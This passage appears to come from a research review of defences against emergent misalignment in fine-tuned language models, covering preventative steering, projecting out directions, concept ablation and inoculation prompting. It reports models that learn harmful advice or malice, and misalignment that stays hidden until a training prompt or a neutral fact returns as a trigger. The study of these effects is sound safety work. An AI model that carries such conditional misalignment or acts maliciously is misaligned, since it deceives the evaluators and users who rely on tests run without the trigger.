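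The model might also have learned to give harmful advice only when the reckless-speaker directions are missing. It trained on the harmful answers with the projection in place, but Nadaf tested it without the projection. Testing it with the projection still on would help to rule out this possibility, just as testing a steered model with its vector restored helps to reveal a conditional trait.

Nadaf's result looks very different from that of neutralizing, which removed the gradient along the malice direction in every layer and prevented almost nothing. The difference may come from the forward pass. With neutralizing, later layers still receive the malice component and can learn to use it, whereas Nadaf's projection leaves them nothing to use along the removed directions. Nadaf also found that removing the subspace only from the gradient of the weights had no effect on misalignment. The comparison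 is only suggestive, though, because the experiments differ in model, data and number of directions.

### Adding the directions, and removing them later

When Nadaf added these directions to the original model at test time, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned. At the strength that produced this rate, the model was more misaligned than the fine-tuned one on seven of eight standard questions, by an average of 36 percentage points. At the next higher strength, many answers became incoherent, but 87% of the coherent ones were misaligned.

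The directions are therefore enough to produce misalignment, and removing them throughout training prevents it. But removing them from an already misaligned model at test time cut misalignment by only about a third. The fine-tuned model may have developed other ways of producing misaligned answers. The edit could also be weaker at that stage because training has already adapted the rest of the model to produce harmful advice. Nadaf's experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

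Removal at test time works somewhat better with a direction taken from the misaligned model itself. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on bad medical advice. They then computed a direction as the average difference between the model's activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Removing this direction from a band of layers cut misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, while removing a random direction left the rate near 22%. Removing it from every layer lowered the rate to 3.1% but made the answers less coherent.

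Drake and Eberstadt also tried an "evil" persona vector built from the model before fine-tuning. Removing this vector did not reduce misalignment, although adding it to the original model had produced misaligned answers. A direction can therefore cause misalignment when added, even if a particular fine-tuned model does not rely on it.

### Concept ablation fine-tuning

An earlier method, concept ablation fine-tuning, also projects chosen directions out of the activations during fine-tuning and restores them for testing. Helena Casademunt and colleagues, who introduced it in 2025, find candidate directions with principal component analysis or with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a sum of learned features. According to Drake and Eberstadt, the principal component version reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about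 sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B.

Nadaf points out that the method needs a model that has already become misaligned on the data, which means training twice. Nadaf avoids the extra training run by taking directions from the original model. Directions from a misaligned model may fit the data better, but they may also capture the subject or format of the training examples.

Drake and Eberstadt tested a simpler version with a single direction, again the average difference between misaligned and aligned answers. They removed this direction from five late layers of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct during LoRA training on insecure code, then tested the model without the edit. Across three training runs, 4.75% to 5.50% of answers were misaligned when they trained without the edit, and 0.75% to 1.62% when they trained with the direction removed. When they removed a random direction instead, 4.38% to 6.00% were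 misaligned.

Unlike Nadaf's model, this one kept most of its narrow behaviour. About 8.0% of its coherent code was insecure, compared with 10.4% after training with the random direction removed. The kind of training data may explain why the two models differ. Learning to give reckless medical or financial advice is very close to learning the role of a bad adviser, but a model can learn to write insecure code without taking on that role.

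Drake and Eberstadt think the misalignment direction offers the model a shortcut. Before training, moving activations slightly along it lowers the loss on insecure code, so a small LoRA can fit the data partly by using a direction that already exists. Removing the direction forces the model to learn the coding task in some other way. Their measurements only partly support this explanation, because the slope of the loss along the direction was −0.52 for insecure code and −0.37 for secure code, so most of the effect is not specific to insecure code.

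Preventing a model from using a direction seems to require removing it completely. Nadaf says Chen and colleagues tried to penalise changes along the trait direction during training, but this failed because the model came to represent the trait along other directions. Nadaf's projection still worked after a second pass through the data. It removed several directions at once, which may have left the model fewer alternatives.

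### Steering away from the trait

If adding a malice vector during training teaches the weights to resist malice, subtracting it should teach them to supply more. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the data required a trait level of 6, and the weights ended at w = 6 − s, where s was the amount that steering supplied. If steering subtracts 4, s is −4 and the weights end at 10. Once the steering is removed, the model has a trait level of 10, compared with 6 after training without steering.

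Relief also predicts a stronger trait after training, because a model steered away from the trait finds answers that show it more surprising and so has more to learn from them. Conditioning gives no reason to expect this, since a model that learned malice only in the presence of the subtracted vector should become less malicious when the vector is removed. Steering away therefore can't distinguish relief from counter-push, but it can show whether the weights compensate for a vector in ways that persist after its removal.

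Drake and Eberstadt found this compensation when they trained models on bad medical advice and updated all the weights. They subtracted the misalignment direction at three middle layers during training and removed the steering for testing. The table gives each model's average share of misaligned answers over three training runs.

| Model | No steering | Steering away | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
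| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2% | 49.7% | 15.5% to 19.4% (range) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.2% | 28.4% | 12.0% |

Steering away increased misalignment in every run. Nadaf cites a rise from 24% to 51% in an earlier version of the work, which had only one run per condition. The later version confirms the effect in the smaller model and adds results for the larger one. Misalignment in the 32B model rose even within coherent prose, from 23.5–29.5% to 35.6–45.1%, so the effect is not an artefact of incoherent answers.

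The random vectors instead left the models less misaligned than ordinary training did, perhaps because they impaired learning from the medical data in general. Subtracting the misalignment direction presumably impairs learning too, but the weights compensate for the subtraction, which increases misalignment more than any such impairment reduces it.

More steering didn't always produce more misalignment. In one run with the 7B model, the misalignment rate rose from 24.0% with no steering to 37.8% at strength 2 and 51.2% at strength 4. In the 32B model, the corresponding rates were 22.1%, 33.5% and 31.3%. The one-dimensional example predicts a steady increase, but beyond some steering strength, a real model may not be able to compensate fully for the displaced activation while fitting the training answers.

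Samyani's comparison of the two defences includes similar tests, with mixed results. One model learned to answer mathematics problems in Spanish, French and German from equal amounts of data. Subtracting a Spanish vector during training made it answer in Spanish much more often afterwards. Steering away also increased sycophancy in a small Gemma model and emergent misalignment in a Mistral model trained on reward hacks. The reward hacking result is weaker evidence because it relies on the eight-question test criticised earlier.

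Samyani also trained Qwen3-32B on obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, and subtracting the "evil" vector did not increase misalignment. The vector may have been a poor match for what this model learned, since adding it at test time produced little misalignment in the original model or the trained ones. But adding it during training still prevented emergent misalignment, so its weak effect at test time doesn't fully explain why subtracting it did not increase misalignment.

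Prompts are harder to reverse than vectors. In Samyani's language experiments, telling the model during training never to speak Spanish reduced its use of Spanish afterwards, even though this instruction is the opposite of an inoculation prompt and might have been expected to increase it. A prompt that forbids a trait still mentions it, which may evoke the trait enough to act as a weak inoculation. Subtracting a vector is the exact opposite of adding it, at least in the activations at that layer.

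### Why removing and subtracting have different effects

Drake and Eberstadt reduced misalignment by removing a direction while training on insecure code, but increased it by subtracting a similar direction while training on bad medical advice. They attribute the difference to the data. Insecure code contains no openly harmful text, so they think the misalignment direction is only a shortcut for learning it, and a model without the shortcut finds another solution. Bad medical advice is openly harmful, so they think the direction is part of any solution the model is likely to find, and that subtracting the direction makes the model build more of it.

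But Drake and Eberstadt also used a different edit for each kind of data, removing the direction when training on code and subtracting it when training on medical advice. Nadaf removed a subspace while training on openly harmful advice, and misalignment disappeared instead of increasing. This suggests that the type of edit matters more than the type of data. It isn't conclusive, because Nadaf trained a LoRA while Drake and Eberstadt's medical runs updated every weight. Removing the direction in those medical runs would test this directly.

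The mathematics also gives a reason to expect different effects. Let a be the component of an activation along the unit vector u. The edits change what the later layers receive along u, and how much of the training signal gets back to the earlier layers:

| Edit during training | Later layers receive | Signal that reaches earlier layers along u |
|---|---|---|
| Steering towards, by ε | a + ε | Weaker, or reversed if ε is large |
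| Steering away, by ε | a − ε | Usually stronger towards the trait |
| Projecting out | 0 | None |
| Neutralizing the gradient | a | None |

Steering shifts the activation by a fixed amount, and the weights can learn an opposite shift that cancels it. If training subtracts ε from a, the activation's component along the trait direction, then raising a by ε restores what the later layers received before, and the increase remains when the steering stops. Under a projection, the later layers receive zero along that direction whatever the value of a, so raising a can't lower the loss. Training therefore doesn't push the weights toward a larger a, which would make the trait appear once the projection is removed.

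Subtracting a vector is also a crude edit, because it shifts every activation by the same amount, however much of the trait the activation carried. In the earlier worked example, the average projection was 2.0 in the starting model and 6.2 in the fine-tuned one. Projecting out the vector sets both to zero. Subtracting it at strength 2 lowers each by 10, to −8.0 and −3.8, which are both far below zero.

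This also explains a result that surprised Drake and Eberstadt. They steered Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct towards the misalignment direction while training all its weights on insecure code. The rate of misaligned answers was 0.50%, the same as without steering, and 0.58% with a random vector. They conclude that steering towards misalignment during training can't install it, even though adding a misalignment direction at test time can cause it. Both relief and counter-push predict this result. While the vector supplies the trait, training pushes the weights less towards producing it, so the model should not be misaligned once the vector is removed. But the experiment can't show that steering protected the model, because training on the same data without steering produced almost no misalignment.

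## Where the trait direction sits after training

After preventative steering, a model's activations project less onto the trait direction than they did before fine-tuning, so the direction stays suppressed even after the vector is removed. After inoculation prompting, they project slightly more onto it than before fine-tuning, so inoculation only limits how far training moves the model towards the trait. However, a model can still have the trait when the direction is suppressed.

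### Comparing the finished models

Grant and colleagues ran four versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the harsher malicious training examples, without the vector or the inoculation prompts, and measured the average projection on the malice direction at layer 20. All four models read the same text, so the words in the answers can't explain the differences in projection.

| Training | Projection relative to the starting model | Malice score |
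|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 0.0 |
| Undefended | +5.7 | 91.7 |
| Inoculation, three prompts | +2.2 | 31.6 |
| Steering, strength 2 | −7.0 | 33.3 |

The starting model's own projection was −22.9. This number is meaningful only in comparison with other models' projections, because activations share a large component that is unrelated to the trait and shifts every projection. A negative projection therefore doesn't mean that the model was the opposite of malicious. In the earlier three-number example, the average malicious activation, (5, 2, 2), has a projection of 4.6, and the average ordinary one, (2, −2, 2), has a projection of −0.4. Adding (−20, −10, 0) to every activation changes these to −15.4 and −20.4. Both are now negative, but the trait vector is the same and the gap between them is still 5. The next layer also rescales each activation before using it, so the rest of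 the model never receives the raw value.

The inoculation result fits partial relief. The projection moved 39% as far as in undefended training, and the malice score reached 34% of the undefended score, so the model seems to have learned roughly a third of the trait. This estimate applies only when the inoculation prompt is absent. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026), inoculated models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt but 48.1% with the training prompt restored, so a low reading without the prompt doesn't show that the trait is gone.

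The steered model's projection ended below its starting level, as counter-push predicts, but its malice score rose. The starting model showed no malice, whereas about 30% of the steered model's answers scored 50 or more for malice, which is more than a slight change of tone. The steered model was about as malicious as the inoculated one, although their projections differ by 9.2 and lie on opposite sides of the starting level.

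The steered model may have learned malice through other directions while training pushed it back along the malice direction. In the experiment that neutralized the gradient, a model became malicious without any direct signal along that direction. The layers after the steered one also trained on activations that included the vector, so they may now respond differently to the same projection.

The measurement shows that the weights compensated for the vector and that some of this compensation remained after training. The weights should offset a random vector in the same way, so the fall in the projection isn't specific to malice.

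### What stops the shift

Grant and colleagues also measured the projection throughout training, on 100 examples. With steering, it fell from −22.8 to about −30.2 and varied by only 0.6 over the second half of training. With no defence, it rose to −16.8.

The shift stops because the model still has to fit the training answers. At first, the vector moves the activations further along the malice direction than those answers require, so training pushes them back. As the weights learn an offset, the sum of the activation and the vector gets closer to what the answers require, and the push weakens. If the offset became too large, the sum would be too low to predict malicious answers as well, and training would push the activations forward again. In the one-dimensional example, the two pressures balance at w = c − s. The real training signal also faded to nearly zero by the end of the steered run.

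This balance requires the loss to rise as the activations move away from the best position. Nadaf tested whether Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's loss was unusually flat along the reckless-speaker directions, which would leave little to resist a shift. Near the starting model, the loss grew with the square of the distance (the fitted exponent was 2.001 at every layer tested), so resistance increases in proportion to the displacement, as with a stretched spring.

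Very strong steering overcomes this resistance. Grant and colleagues trained models with an earlier version of the malice vector at strengths of 100 to 5,000, then removed the vector and measured the projection.

| Steering strength | Final projection |
|---|---|
| 2 | −30.2 |
| 100 | −862.0 |
| 500 | −982.0 |
| 1,000 | −556.1 |
| 5,000 | +32.3 |

No model trained at strength 100 or above scored higher than 0.3 for malice, but the low scores reflect only a collapse in coherence that left the models unable to write sentences. For example, the model trained at strength 100 answered a question about conflict between groups with fragments of program code, repeating "setBackgroundColor".

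At strength 2, the steered model's projection ended 13.4 below the undefended model's, or 6.7 per unit of strength. If the weights kept compensating at that rate, the projection would be about −690 at strength 100 and −3,400 at strength 500. The actual value at 100 is further out than this, so the weights may have offset the vector, but only by moving the activations far outside the range in which the model works. At 500 and above, the weights appear to have fallen well short of offsetting the vector. The comparison is approximate because the two versions of the vector may differ in length.

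At strength 5,000, the model had a higher projection than the undefended model but showed no malice. A high or low projection is therefore hard to interpret without a coherence score.

### Reducing a trait the model already has

If this balance decides where training ends, the model's starting point should matter little. Grant and colleagues' results for a heavily malicious model support this. Steering lowered its malice score by 61.0 points, to about 30, close to the 33.3 that the same steering produced in a model that started with no malice. The three inoculation prompts lowered the score by only 0.7 points.

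A single fixed prompt reduces an existing trait more than a changing set of prompts does, but the reduction is still modest. Grant and colleagues tested this on three moderately malicious models that had already trained on malicious data for different lengths of time. The table gives the malice scores.

| Earlier training | Before | Further undefended training | One fixed prompt (average of six) | Three prompts | Steering, strength 2 |
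|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 439 steps | 34.3 | 30.3 | 25.5 | 29.9 | 2.1 |
| 146 steps | 41.3 | 32.5 | 23.8 | 26.3 | 1.7 |
| 100 steps | 35.0 | 32.7 | 22.3 | 28.4 | 2.1 |

The fixed prompt's effect, measured against undefended training, was about twice as large in the two models with shorter earlier training. Grant and colleagues suggest that longer training leaves less loss for a prompt to reduce. The models also differed in random seed, so training length may not be the only cause.

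Relief alone would stop a model from learning more malice, but it wouldn't remove existing malice. Part of the decline happened without any defence, and the rest may be a weak form of counter-push. Prompting a moderately malicious model to be cruel can make it worse than its training answers, so training then corrects it towards them. If the answers are already extreme, the prompt can't make the model much worse than them, which would explain why it barely affected the heavily malicious model.

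The methods also differ on other traits. Steering lowered an existing habit of talking like a pirate from 87.9 to 12.9, and one of writing in capitals from 97.8 to 25.1. The inoculation prompts left these at 80.2 and 96.6. Hallucination was again the exception, since steering did not reduce it.

### Falling below the starting level

Optimism is a better trait than malice for testing whether a defense can push a trait below its starting level, because the starting model's malice score is already zero and can't fall. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 77.7 for optimism before fine-tuning. Training on optimistic answers without a defense raised the score to 88.7. With inoculation it ended at 78.5, close to where it began, and with steering it ended at 67.5, about 10 points lower than it began. For this trait, the inoculation result fits relief and the steering result fits counter-push.

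Another test is to train on data that wouldn't teach the trait. In *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi found that steering brought sycophancy and hallucination down to about zero both with correct medical answers and with answers the model had written itself. The self-written answers are the stricter test because a model has almost nothing new to learn from its own typical output.

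Relief can't explain this decline, so training must have changed the weights to counteract the vector itself. In the one-dimensional example, this is the case where c is 0 and the weights end at −s.

MMLU scores hardly changed, so the suppression did no obvious damage to the model's abilities. But a trait score and a knowledge test would not detect many possible side effects. For example, a model that has learned to resist sycophancy might disagree with users who are right.

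### Side effects on refusal and learning

Tang and colleagues looked for side effects on whether models refuse harmful requests. They trained three models on hallucinated answers while steering them towards hallucination, then tested them on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. The attack success rate is the share of requests for which the model gave harmful help.

| Model | Attack success, no steering | Attack success, strength 3 | Hallucination, strength 3 |
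|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

Steering towards hallucination made the models refuse far more often, but most of the hallucination remained. Most of the increase in refusals came at strengths up to 1.25, where hallucination was still above 96% in every model. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points across strengths, so a capability test would not have revealed the change.

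One possible explanation is that the hallucination vector includes a general willingness to answer. A model that invents a fact answers where a more careful model would decline, and complying with a harmful request is a similar choice. Training the weights to counteract such a vector would make the model decline more often in both situations.

Another possibility is that steering mostly offset damage from the training data. Without steering, attacks succeeded much more often after training on hallucinated answers than after training on sycophantic ones (61% against 8% in Llama), so the hallucinated answers seem to have weakened refusal on their own. The vector may then have kept the models from learning to comply, as relief would predict. Repeating the experiment on data that leaves refusal intact would help separate the two explanations.

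Steering towards sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects. In Llama, attack success on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance with unsafe requests on the XSTest benchmark fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. In the larger Qwen model, attack success on HarmBench did not change, but compliance on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. Each result comes from a single training run and has no confidence interval, so the small shifts could be noise. The large drops after hallucination steering are less likely to be noise, because they appear in all three models.

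Steering can also interfere with what a model is supposed to learn. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct towards malice at strength 5 while training it on harmful answers in four fields. Broad misalignment fell by an average of 96.6%. Harmful answers in the training subject also fell, from 51.7% to 29.7% for medicine and from 22.7% to 3.9% for law, but barely changed for code. Bad legal advice is close to malice, so these reductions could be an effect on the trait.

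Their tests on harmless tasks are more informative about unrelated learning. The steered model still learned algebra with redefined symbols, and it scored 48.8% on questions in Faroese, compared with 41.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. Steering did much worse in reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved 66.3% of a set of school mathematics problems before training and 90.7% after ordinary reinforcement learning. After training with the malice vector, it solved 66.0% at strength 1 and 38.3% at strength 5. After training with an inoculation prompt, it solved 91.0%.

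In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training answers while the vector is active. If the vector makes those answers worse, the model has fewer good solutions to learn from. It may also learn ways of solving problems that stop working without the vector. In supervised fine-tuning, the answers are fixed in advance, so the vector can't make them worse. The vector, the data and the kind of training therefore all affect whether steering changes only the trait.

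### When the projection and the behaviour disagree

*Does Inoculation Prompting Remove or Mask Emergent Misalignment?* (Kosaraju and Muramalla, 2025) is a student project from a deep-learning course at MIT. Kosaraju and Muramalla fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on secure or insecure code, each with and without a prompt asking for insecure code. They used neutral prompts to measure how far each model had moved from the starting model along the malice direction. They also gave each model 150 harmful requests and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether the model complied.

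| Training | Shift along the malice direction | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Secure code | −2.9 | 86.67% |
| Insecure code | −1.2 | 96.67% |
| Secure code with inoculation | −10.5 | 97.33% |
| Insecure code with inoculation | −11.8 | 98.00% |

The inoculated models had moved furthest from malice but complied most often. Kosaraju and Muramalla conclude that inoculation makes models more vulnerable, but the evidence for insecure code is very weak because the difference between 96.67% and 98.00% is only two answers out of 150 (p = 0.47). For secure code, the difference is 16 answers, which is harder to attribute to chance in the answers but could still reflect variation between training runs. Compliance was also so high throughout that there was little room for an increase.

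Adding the prompt during training lowered the projection by 10.6 in models trained on insecure code and by 7.6 in models trained on secure code, where there was no bad behaviour to guard against. Much of the fall therefore can't come from the prompt preventing the model from learning bad behaviour. It could come from counter-push, because the prompt asks for insecure code and the training answers are secure, or from some other effect of training with a different prompt.

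The result also differs from that of Grant and colleagues, whose inoculated model moved slightly towards malice. They averaged over the tokens of malicious answers, while the students used the last token of neutral prompts. The students also multiplied by the full persona vector instead of a unit vector and averaged over layers, so the sizes of the shifts aren't comparable. Their project covers one small coding model and did not test whether inoculation had reduced emergent misalignment, so it is too limited to show that inoculation generally weakens refusal.

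Still, the mismatch is a reason to be careful about judging safety from a projection, since the model that looked safest of the four on the malice direction answered the most harmful requests. A model can give dangerous instructions without malice, just because it is trying to be helpful, so a projection on the malice direction may miss a loss of refusal.

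## What returns when the training prompt is restored

The projections in the previous section came from models running without their steering vector or training prompt, as people would use them. These projections can't distinguish a model that never learned the trait from one that learned it but shows it only after the training prompt, because both give ordinary answers to ordinary prompts and can have an ordinary projection.

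A small example shows how weights can store a trait that such a measurement misses. A LoRA of rank 1 adds (a · x)b to a layer's output, ignoring a scale factor, where x is the layer's input and a and b are learned vectors. Suppose b points along the malice direction and a is (1, 0). If the input is (0, 3) without the training prompt, the LoRA adds nothing, so a projection measured without the prompt would not detect b. If the prompt changes the input to (2, 3), the LoRA adds 2b.

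Researchers therefore have to restore the prompt, and also give it to the starting model, which may obey it too. The useful number is the difference

E(p) = T_trained(p) − T_start(p)

where T is how often a model shows the trait under the prompt p. If training taught the model nothing about the trait, E is close to zero for every prompt. If the model learned a conditional trait, E is close to zero for ordinary prompts but positive for the training prompt, and perhaps for others that resemble it.

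### Conditional misalignment

Dubiński and colleagues use the term conditional misalignment for broad misbehaviour that appears only when a prompt resembles the training data. They suggest that fine-tuning lowers the loss partly by changing the model's general tendencies and partly by teaching it tendencies that depend on context. Inoculation would then reduce the change in general tendencies but leave much of the context-dependent learning. *Don't Inoculate Everything* similarly describes inoculation as encouraging the model to treat the trait as conditional on the prompt. It also reports that inoculating selectively, instead of adding the same prompt to every example, narrows the range of prompts that bring the trait back.

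To test inoculation, Dubiński's team fine-tuned eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the malicious system prompt from Tan and colleagues' experiments. They then asked the models unrelated questions under other system prompts. Harmless prompts, such as one telling the model to seek the truth, brought misaligned answers back. The same prompts didn't produce misaligned answers in the original GPT-4.1 or in models trained on secure code, so E was positive even for harmless prompts.

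A second experiment used 90 questions with answers that match Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The inoculation prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Models trained without it gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the format of those 90 examples. Seven of ten inoculated models did so at most 1% of the time when tested without a system prompt. Restoring the inoculation prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%, far above the 31% in models trained without it. Even a prompt with the opposite meaning brought the persona back at substantial rates.

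The size of this effect varied widely. Under one loosely related prompt, some models never called themselves Hitler, while others did so up to 90% of the time. When models were trained with a different inoculation prompt, the persona returned only under system prompts very close to that one. Broad misalignment changed much less than the name the models gave. In the inoculated models, it rose from 6% without a system prompt to 13% with the inoculation prompt, compared with 11% in models trained without inoculation.

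Giving the model a benign reason for the data can also leave misalignment that appears only when a prompt resembles the training prompts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for a security class. As in the original work, they found almost no misalignment on the standard questions, but the rate rose to 7.1% when they put a similar request for teaching material around each question. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wording. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3%.

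Conditional misalignment was often weaker when the training answers were less surprising to the model. The researchers prompted GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B to answer trivia questions wrongly on purpose, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each set of answers under the prompt that produced it. With that prompt restored, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6% after training on Qwen's. Training on a model's own answers also reduced conditional misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1, but not in Qwen3-32B. When the researchers graded training answers by how surprising they were to the model, as measured by the loss, conditional misalignment rose with surprise.

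This suggests how relief and conditioning can work together. A prompt that explains the answers almost completely leaves little loss, so the model learns little. If it explains them only partly, the remaining loss still changes the weights, and the model does all of that learning with the prompt present.

### When a neutral prompt protects

If conditioning were the whole explanation, any sentence repeated in every training example should protect the model, whatever the sentence means. Riché and Warncke found some support for this. Irrelevant prompts, such as a fact about Venus, partly or fully suppressed some traits, and one reduced the emergent misalignment that insecure code produced. Training with Qwen's default system prompt and testing with a request to be helpful also reduced this misalignment, without any inoculation. But when they repeated the experiment with capitalised Spanish answers,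 irrelevant prompts suppressed neither the Spanish nor the capitals.

Grant and colleagues found in their main experiments that neutral cues gave almost no protection. They later varied the training length, the number of prompts and the tokens that count towards the loss. In every case, models trained with a neutral or irrelevant prompt showed at least 92% as much malice as models trained without any defence. Tan and colleagues also found that only prompts related to the trait were effective.

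One difference between these experiments is how much of the context changes at test time, though this can't fully explain their different results. Grant and colleagues put the cue in the user's message and kept the same system prompt for training and testing. In their emergent misalignment experiments, Riché and Warncke used the cue as the system prompt and replaced it with another for testing. Grant's team also tried the training recipe of Tan and colleagues, which uses the cue as the only system prompt and tests the model with its default one, but neutral and irrelevant prompts still gave no protection.

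The kind of trait may matter more. In Grant's experiments, every training answer is malicious and the test measures that same malice. In experiments on emergent misalignment, the training answers are bad in one narrow way, and the test measures a side effect on unrelated questions. A small change of context might remove a side effect but not the behaviour the model was trained on directly. In the experiment on bad medical advice, for example, one irrelevant prompt reduced the broad misalignment but not the bad advice. The kind of trait can't explain every result either, since irrelevant prompts also suppressed some traits that the training answers showed directly, such as writing in French. No experiment has yet varied only the kind of trait.

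Grant and colleagues did find another kind of conditioning. They had trained all their models under a system prompt that describes the model as a chatbot, and they repeated the test with Qwen's default system prompt. The malice score fell from 33.3 to 4.8 in the steered model and from 31.6 to 1.2 in the inoculated one, but by only 6.7 points in the undefended model. Most of the malice that remained despite either defence therefore depended on the chatbot prompt used in training. This was true even of the steered model, although steering adds no text that could serve as a trigger.

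The undefended model's small drop is hard to compare with the others because its score was close to the top of the scale, where its tendency towards malice could weaken considerably before the score changed much. The other controls fit this explanation. The score fell by 5.3 points in a model trained with a random vector, which had also stayed very malicious, and by 51.1 points in models trained with prompts asking for sycophancy, which had intermediate scores on average.

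A further experiment suggests that a model makes the rest of the data conditional on a prompt only if the prompt explains part of it. When Grant and colleagues trained models on malicious answers in capital letters, a single malicious prompt blocked almost all the capitalisation as well as the malice. A single prompt asking for capitals left only 18% of the malice. Neutral prompts suppressed neither trait by much. Relief explains why each prompt blocks the trait it names, but conditioning seems to better explain why it also blocks the other one. The recipe of Tan and colleagues reduced this spillover. The malicious prompt then left 39% of the capitalisation, and the capitals prompt left 79% of the malice.

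Varying the wording of the prompt weakens its effect. Riché and Warncke replaced a fixed inoculation prompt with thousands of rephrasings, which usually restored the traits they wanted the model to learn but often restored the unwanted ones too. This is expected if conditioning is the explanation, because a fixed sentence is an easy trigger to learn. But the result doesn't rule out Grant and colleagues' suggestion that a fixed prompt works better because it has a consistent effect at every training step.

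### Looking inside inoculated models

A partly pre-registered study posted on a forum in 2026 tested directly whether inoculated models still contain the trait. (In a pre-registered study, the researcher commits to the measurements and analysis before seeing the results.) Its author fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad medical advice with a rank-1 LoRA, changing only the system prompt between the four main versions:

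- no added prompt (undefended training)
- the fixed prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant."
- one of three neutral facts, such as "Iceland has no mosquitoes at all."
- one of 2,500 paraphrases of the malicious prompt

A fifth model trained on correct medical advice with no added prompt. The untouched starting model served as another comparison.

The researcher used the method of Soligo, Turner and colleagues to find a misalignment direction at layer 24 of the undefended model. Removing this direction cut the model's rate of misaligned answers from 24.9% to 3.9% and made its answers slightly more coherent. Removing a random direction lowered the rate only to 21.1%. The direction therefore contributes to the misalignment, at least in the model it came from.

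But it also reflects ordinary medical training. The model trained on correct advice had moved 61% as far along the direction as the undefended model had, yet it gave misaligned answers only 4.0% of the time, about the same as the starting model (3.7%). The researcher therefore also used the correct-advice model as a reference. If p is a model's projection, the share of the misaligned shift that is absent is

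R = (p_undefended − p) / (p_undefended − p_reference)

R is 0 for a model that has moved as far as the undefended one and 1 for a model at the reference level. If we set the starting model's projection to 0 and the undefended model's to 1, the correct-advice model is at 0.612 and the inoculated model, with the fixed malicious prompt, is at 0.286. R is therefore (1 − 0.286) / (1 − 0.612) = 1.84. An R above 1 means that the inoculated model is further from the undefended one than the correct-advice model is.

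The researcher then restored each model's training prompt. Any system prompt shifts the activations somewhat, so the researcher subtracted a reference model's reading under the same prompt from each model's reading. The table also shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely each model's answers to new medical questions matched the bad advice in the training data.

| Training prompt | Misaligned answers, no prompt | R, no prompt | R, prompt restored | Bad medical advice, no prompt | Bad medical advice, prompt restored |
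|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (undefended) | 37.4% | 0 | – | 0.765 | – |
| Fixed malicious prompt | 3.6% | 1.84 | 0.50 | 0.048 | 0.787 |
| Neutral facts | 14.3% | 1.52 | 0.53 | 0.473 | 0.772 |
| Paraphrased malicious prompts | 16.7% | 1.32 | 0.52 | 0.292 | 0.762 |

The misalignment rates come from 41 questions unrelated to medicine. When tested without a prompt, the model trained with the fixed malicious prompt gave misaligned answers no more often than the starting model and seemed not to have learned the bad advice. With the prompt restored, its medical answers matched the training data slightly better than the undefended model's did. Restoring the training prompts also moved all three inoculated models about halfway to the undefended model along the misalignment direction. The tests without a prompt therefore didn't reveal a good deal of what these models had learned.

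These restored-prompt measurements were not pre-registered. The researcher added them after seeing that the planned measurements addressed a narrower question than intended. The pre-registered analysis tested whether meaningful prompts remove more of the internal shift than neutral ones do when both suppress the behaviour equally. It found no difference, with an estimated effect of meaning of −0.007 and an uncertainty range of −0.052 to 0.039. That range is narrow, but the analysis compares only three kinds of training prompt, so the result may not hold for others.

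### The starting model under the same prompt

The inoculated model gave misaligned answers to the eight standard questions 36.8% of the time with its malicious prompt restored, and 0.0% without it. The starting model, which had never trained on bad advice, gave misaligned answers 39.7% of the time under the same prompt, so the inoculated model's answers may reflect the prompt itself rather than hidden misalignment returning. The researcher had pre-registered this comparison, which also covered prompts with the opposite meaning.

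| Model trained with | Prompt at test time | Trained model | Starting model | Difference (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed malicious prompt | Same prompt | 36.8% | 39.7% | −2.9 |
| Fixed malicious prompt | Opposite meaning | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| Neutral facts | Same prompts | 22.6% | 0.2% | +22.4 |
| Neutral facts | Opposite meaning | 22.9% | 0.0% | +22.9 |

The malicious prompt thus made the inoculated model no worse than the starting model. The neutral facts, however, had become a new trigger, because they are harmless to the starting model but bring back misaligned answers in the model trained with them. Kwon and colleagues also tested the starting model under the malicious prompt that raised misalignment to 48.1% in their smaller inoculated models. Only the excess over the starting model's rate can count as evidence of hidden misalignment.

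The neutral-facts model also gave misaligned answers when prompted with facts it hadn't seen in training. The rate was between 17.3% and 23.8% for four facts of the same length as its training sentences, and 24.5% for a longer factual passage. The starting model gave no misaligned answers with any of these prompts. With a plain instruction about style, the neutral-facts model's rate was 0.3%, so the trigger may be factual statements in general, but only one such instruction was tested. The researcher added this test later too. If the result holds up, a neutral prompt is a riskier choice than a malicious one, because ordinary system prompts often contain facts.

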